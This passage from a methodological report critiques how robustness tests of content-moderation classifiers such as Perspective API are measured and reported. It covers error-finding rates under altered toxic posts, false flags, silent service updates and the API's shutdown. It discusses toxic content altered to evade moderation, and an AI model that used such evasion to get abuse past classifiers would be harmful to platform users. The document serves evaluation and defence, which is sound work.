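The abstracts of the MTTM and OASIS papers give the highest EFRs, with the words "up to". A typical rate can be much lower. MTTM's results cover 12 rates for each product and kind of content, including one alteration that every product handled without an error:

| Product and content | Highest EFR | Average of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, abuse | 83.9% | 51.7% |
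| Baidu, advertisements | 52.2% | 32.5% |
| Huawei, advertisements | 82.5% | 45.3% |

(The abstract gives 51% for Baidu, slightly below the highest rate in the results.)

Taking the highest rate also favours lucky results. Suppose a system has a true miss rate of 50% under each of 21 alterations, and the tester tries each one on 50 independent cases. The highest of the 21 measured rates will average about 63%. A tester who wants to report the most effective alteration should therefore test it again on new seeds.

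An average depends on which alterations the testers chose to include. If they add ten that nobody uses and every system handles easily, the average falls. Weighting each alteration by how often people use it would help. OASIS allows a rough attempt, because Wang and colleagues recorded how common each of the 21 alterations was among the 240 altered toxic images in their preliminary study. For abuse, Google's service had a highest EFR of 100% and a simple average of about 56%. Weighting the alterations by how common they were lowers the average to about 35%, mainly because the most common one accounted for 46.3% of the images and the service missed only 6% of cases altered that way.

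These weights also have limits. The 240 images include advertisements and pornography as well as abuse, and some have more than one alteration. The researchers collected them from public platforms, so the set lacks images that moderation had already removed.

A good reason to look at the worst result is that someone determined to post an insult can try one alteration after another. The platform therefore needs to know the share of seeds for which at least one alteration works. That share is at least as high as the highest EFR, and may be much higher.

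But invalid cases distort this measure far more than they distort the ordinary EFR. Suppose each alteration independently makes 10% of its cases harmless, and the system lets through 95% of the harmless cases. With 12 alterations, a system that never misses a toxic case would still let through at least one altered version of about 70% of the seeds. People would need to check the version of each seed that got through before using the figure.

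### Harmless posts flagged by mistake

All these rates come from tests that use only seeds the tester considers toxic. A program that flags every post would therefore have an EFR of 0%, but it would be useless as a moderator.

Wrongly flagged posts matter a great deal because most posts on an ordinary platform are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are toxic, and the system misses 5% of the toxic posts and flags 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 950 toxic posts and 9,900 harmless ones, so about 91% of the posts it flags are harmless. A test that uses only toxic posts would measure the 5% miss rate but not the 10% rate of wrong flags.

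Testers can remedy this by running the same alterations on harmless sentences and counting how many the system flags. Some of the sentences should contain a group's name, a quotation or a reclaimed slur, since classifiers often misjudge those. The datasets used for MTTM include non-toxic items that could serve this purpose.

This second test also estimates $s$ for the correction. The estimate may be too high, because a harmless case made from a toxic seed often still contains traces of the insult, so the system may be more likely to flag it than an ordinary harmless sentence.

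### Services that change or close

A commercial service can change without notice, so a published EFR may soon describe a product that no longer exists. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured such changes in Perspective API. They took about 99,000 text fragments that earlier researchers had scored with the service by September 2020, and scored them again in February 2023. The number it rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% decrease, but the counts give 46%.)

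The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective API to score how toxic the models' output was, and it kept each model's old scores when it added new models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models when the benchmark was about six months old. The main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking, and one model moved from 35th to 23rd. The researchers found no announcement from Perspective API that would explain the largest differences.

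When the system under test also filters the seeds, an update changes the test set as well as the verdicts. Suppose a service flags everything that scores above 0.5. It gives a seed 0.55 and the altered version 0.45, so the test counts an error. An update then lowers both scores by 0.1. The service now misses the seed too, but the filter drops that seed, so the error no longer counts towards the EFR.

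A version number helps only if it identifies one fixed model. Wang and colleagues list the product versions they used for DUO, and the OASIS paper has a similar list. Both give an exact version for Baidu, but they give "builtin/stable" and "builtin/latest" for Google, which are labels that a company can attach to a new model at any time.

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February 2026. Once it closes, nobody will be able to repeat MTTM's tests of it.

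Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the API. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data for language models and 61 used it to evaluate such models. To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Those scores can show how the API scored a plain sentence in the collection, but not how it would score a newly altered one.

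Testers can prepare for such changes by saving every test case with the system's verdict, its score and the date. Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend that a benchmark's maintainers keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. A moderation tester could send the same few hundred unaltered sentences, both toxic and harmless, before and after each test. If many verdicts differ, the service has changed or its answers are unstable, and the tester should rerun the whole test before comparing its results with older ones.

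### The quantities a report should state

Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist for reports that rely on model judges. It asks researchers to say whether they corrected the results, how they chose the calibration sample, and what kinds of chance the intervals include. A report on moderation software needs similar information for each product, kind of content and alteration. The values below continue the invented example of 800 test cases:

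| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Originals, the filter used, and seeds kept | 1,000 originals; the system itself kept 800 (80%) |
| Test cases per seed | 1 |
| EFR, with an interval that allows for shared seeds | 30% (27% to 33%) |
| Reported errors that people confirmed as toxic | 68 of 100 read |
| Flagged cases that people confirmed as toxic | 99 of 100 read |
| Estimated share of valid cases | 90% |
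| Corrected miss rate, with an interval | 22.7% (19% to 26%) |
| Sensitivity and specificity of any model judge, with the number of human labels | no judge used |
| Misses when the tester sends the seeds again unaltered, in the same medium | 2% |
| Harmless sentences flagged, plain and altered | 3% and 5% |
| Test dates, product version, categories and threshold | 1 to 3 October 2026; version 2.1; hate speech; 0.7 |
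| Control sentences whose verdict changed during the test | 1 of 300 |
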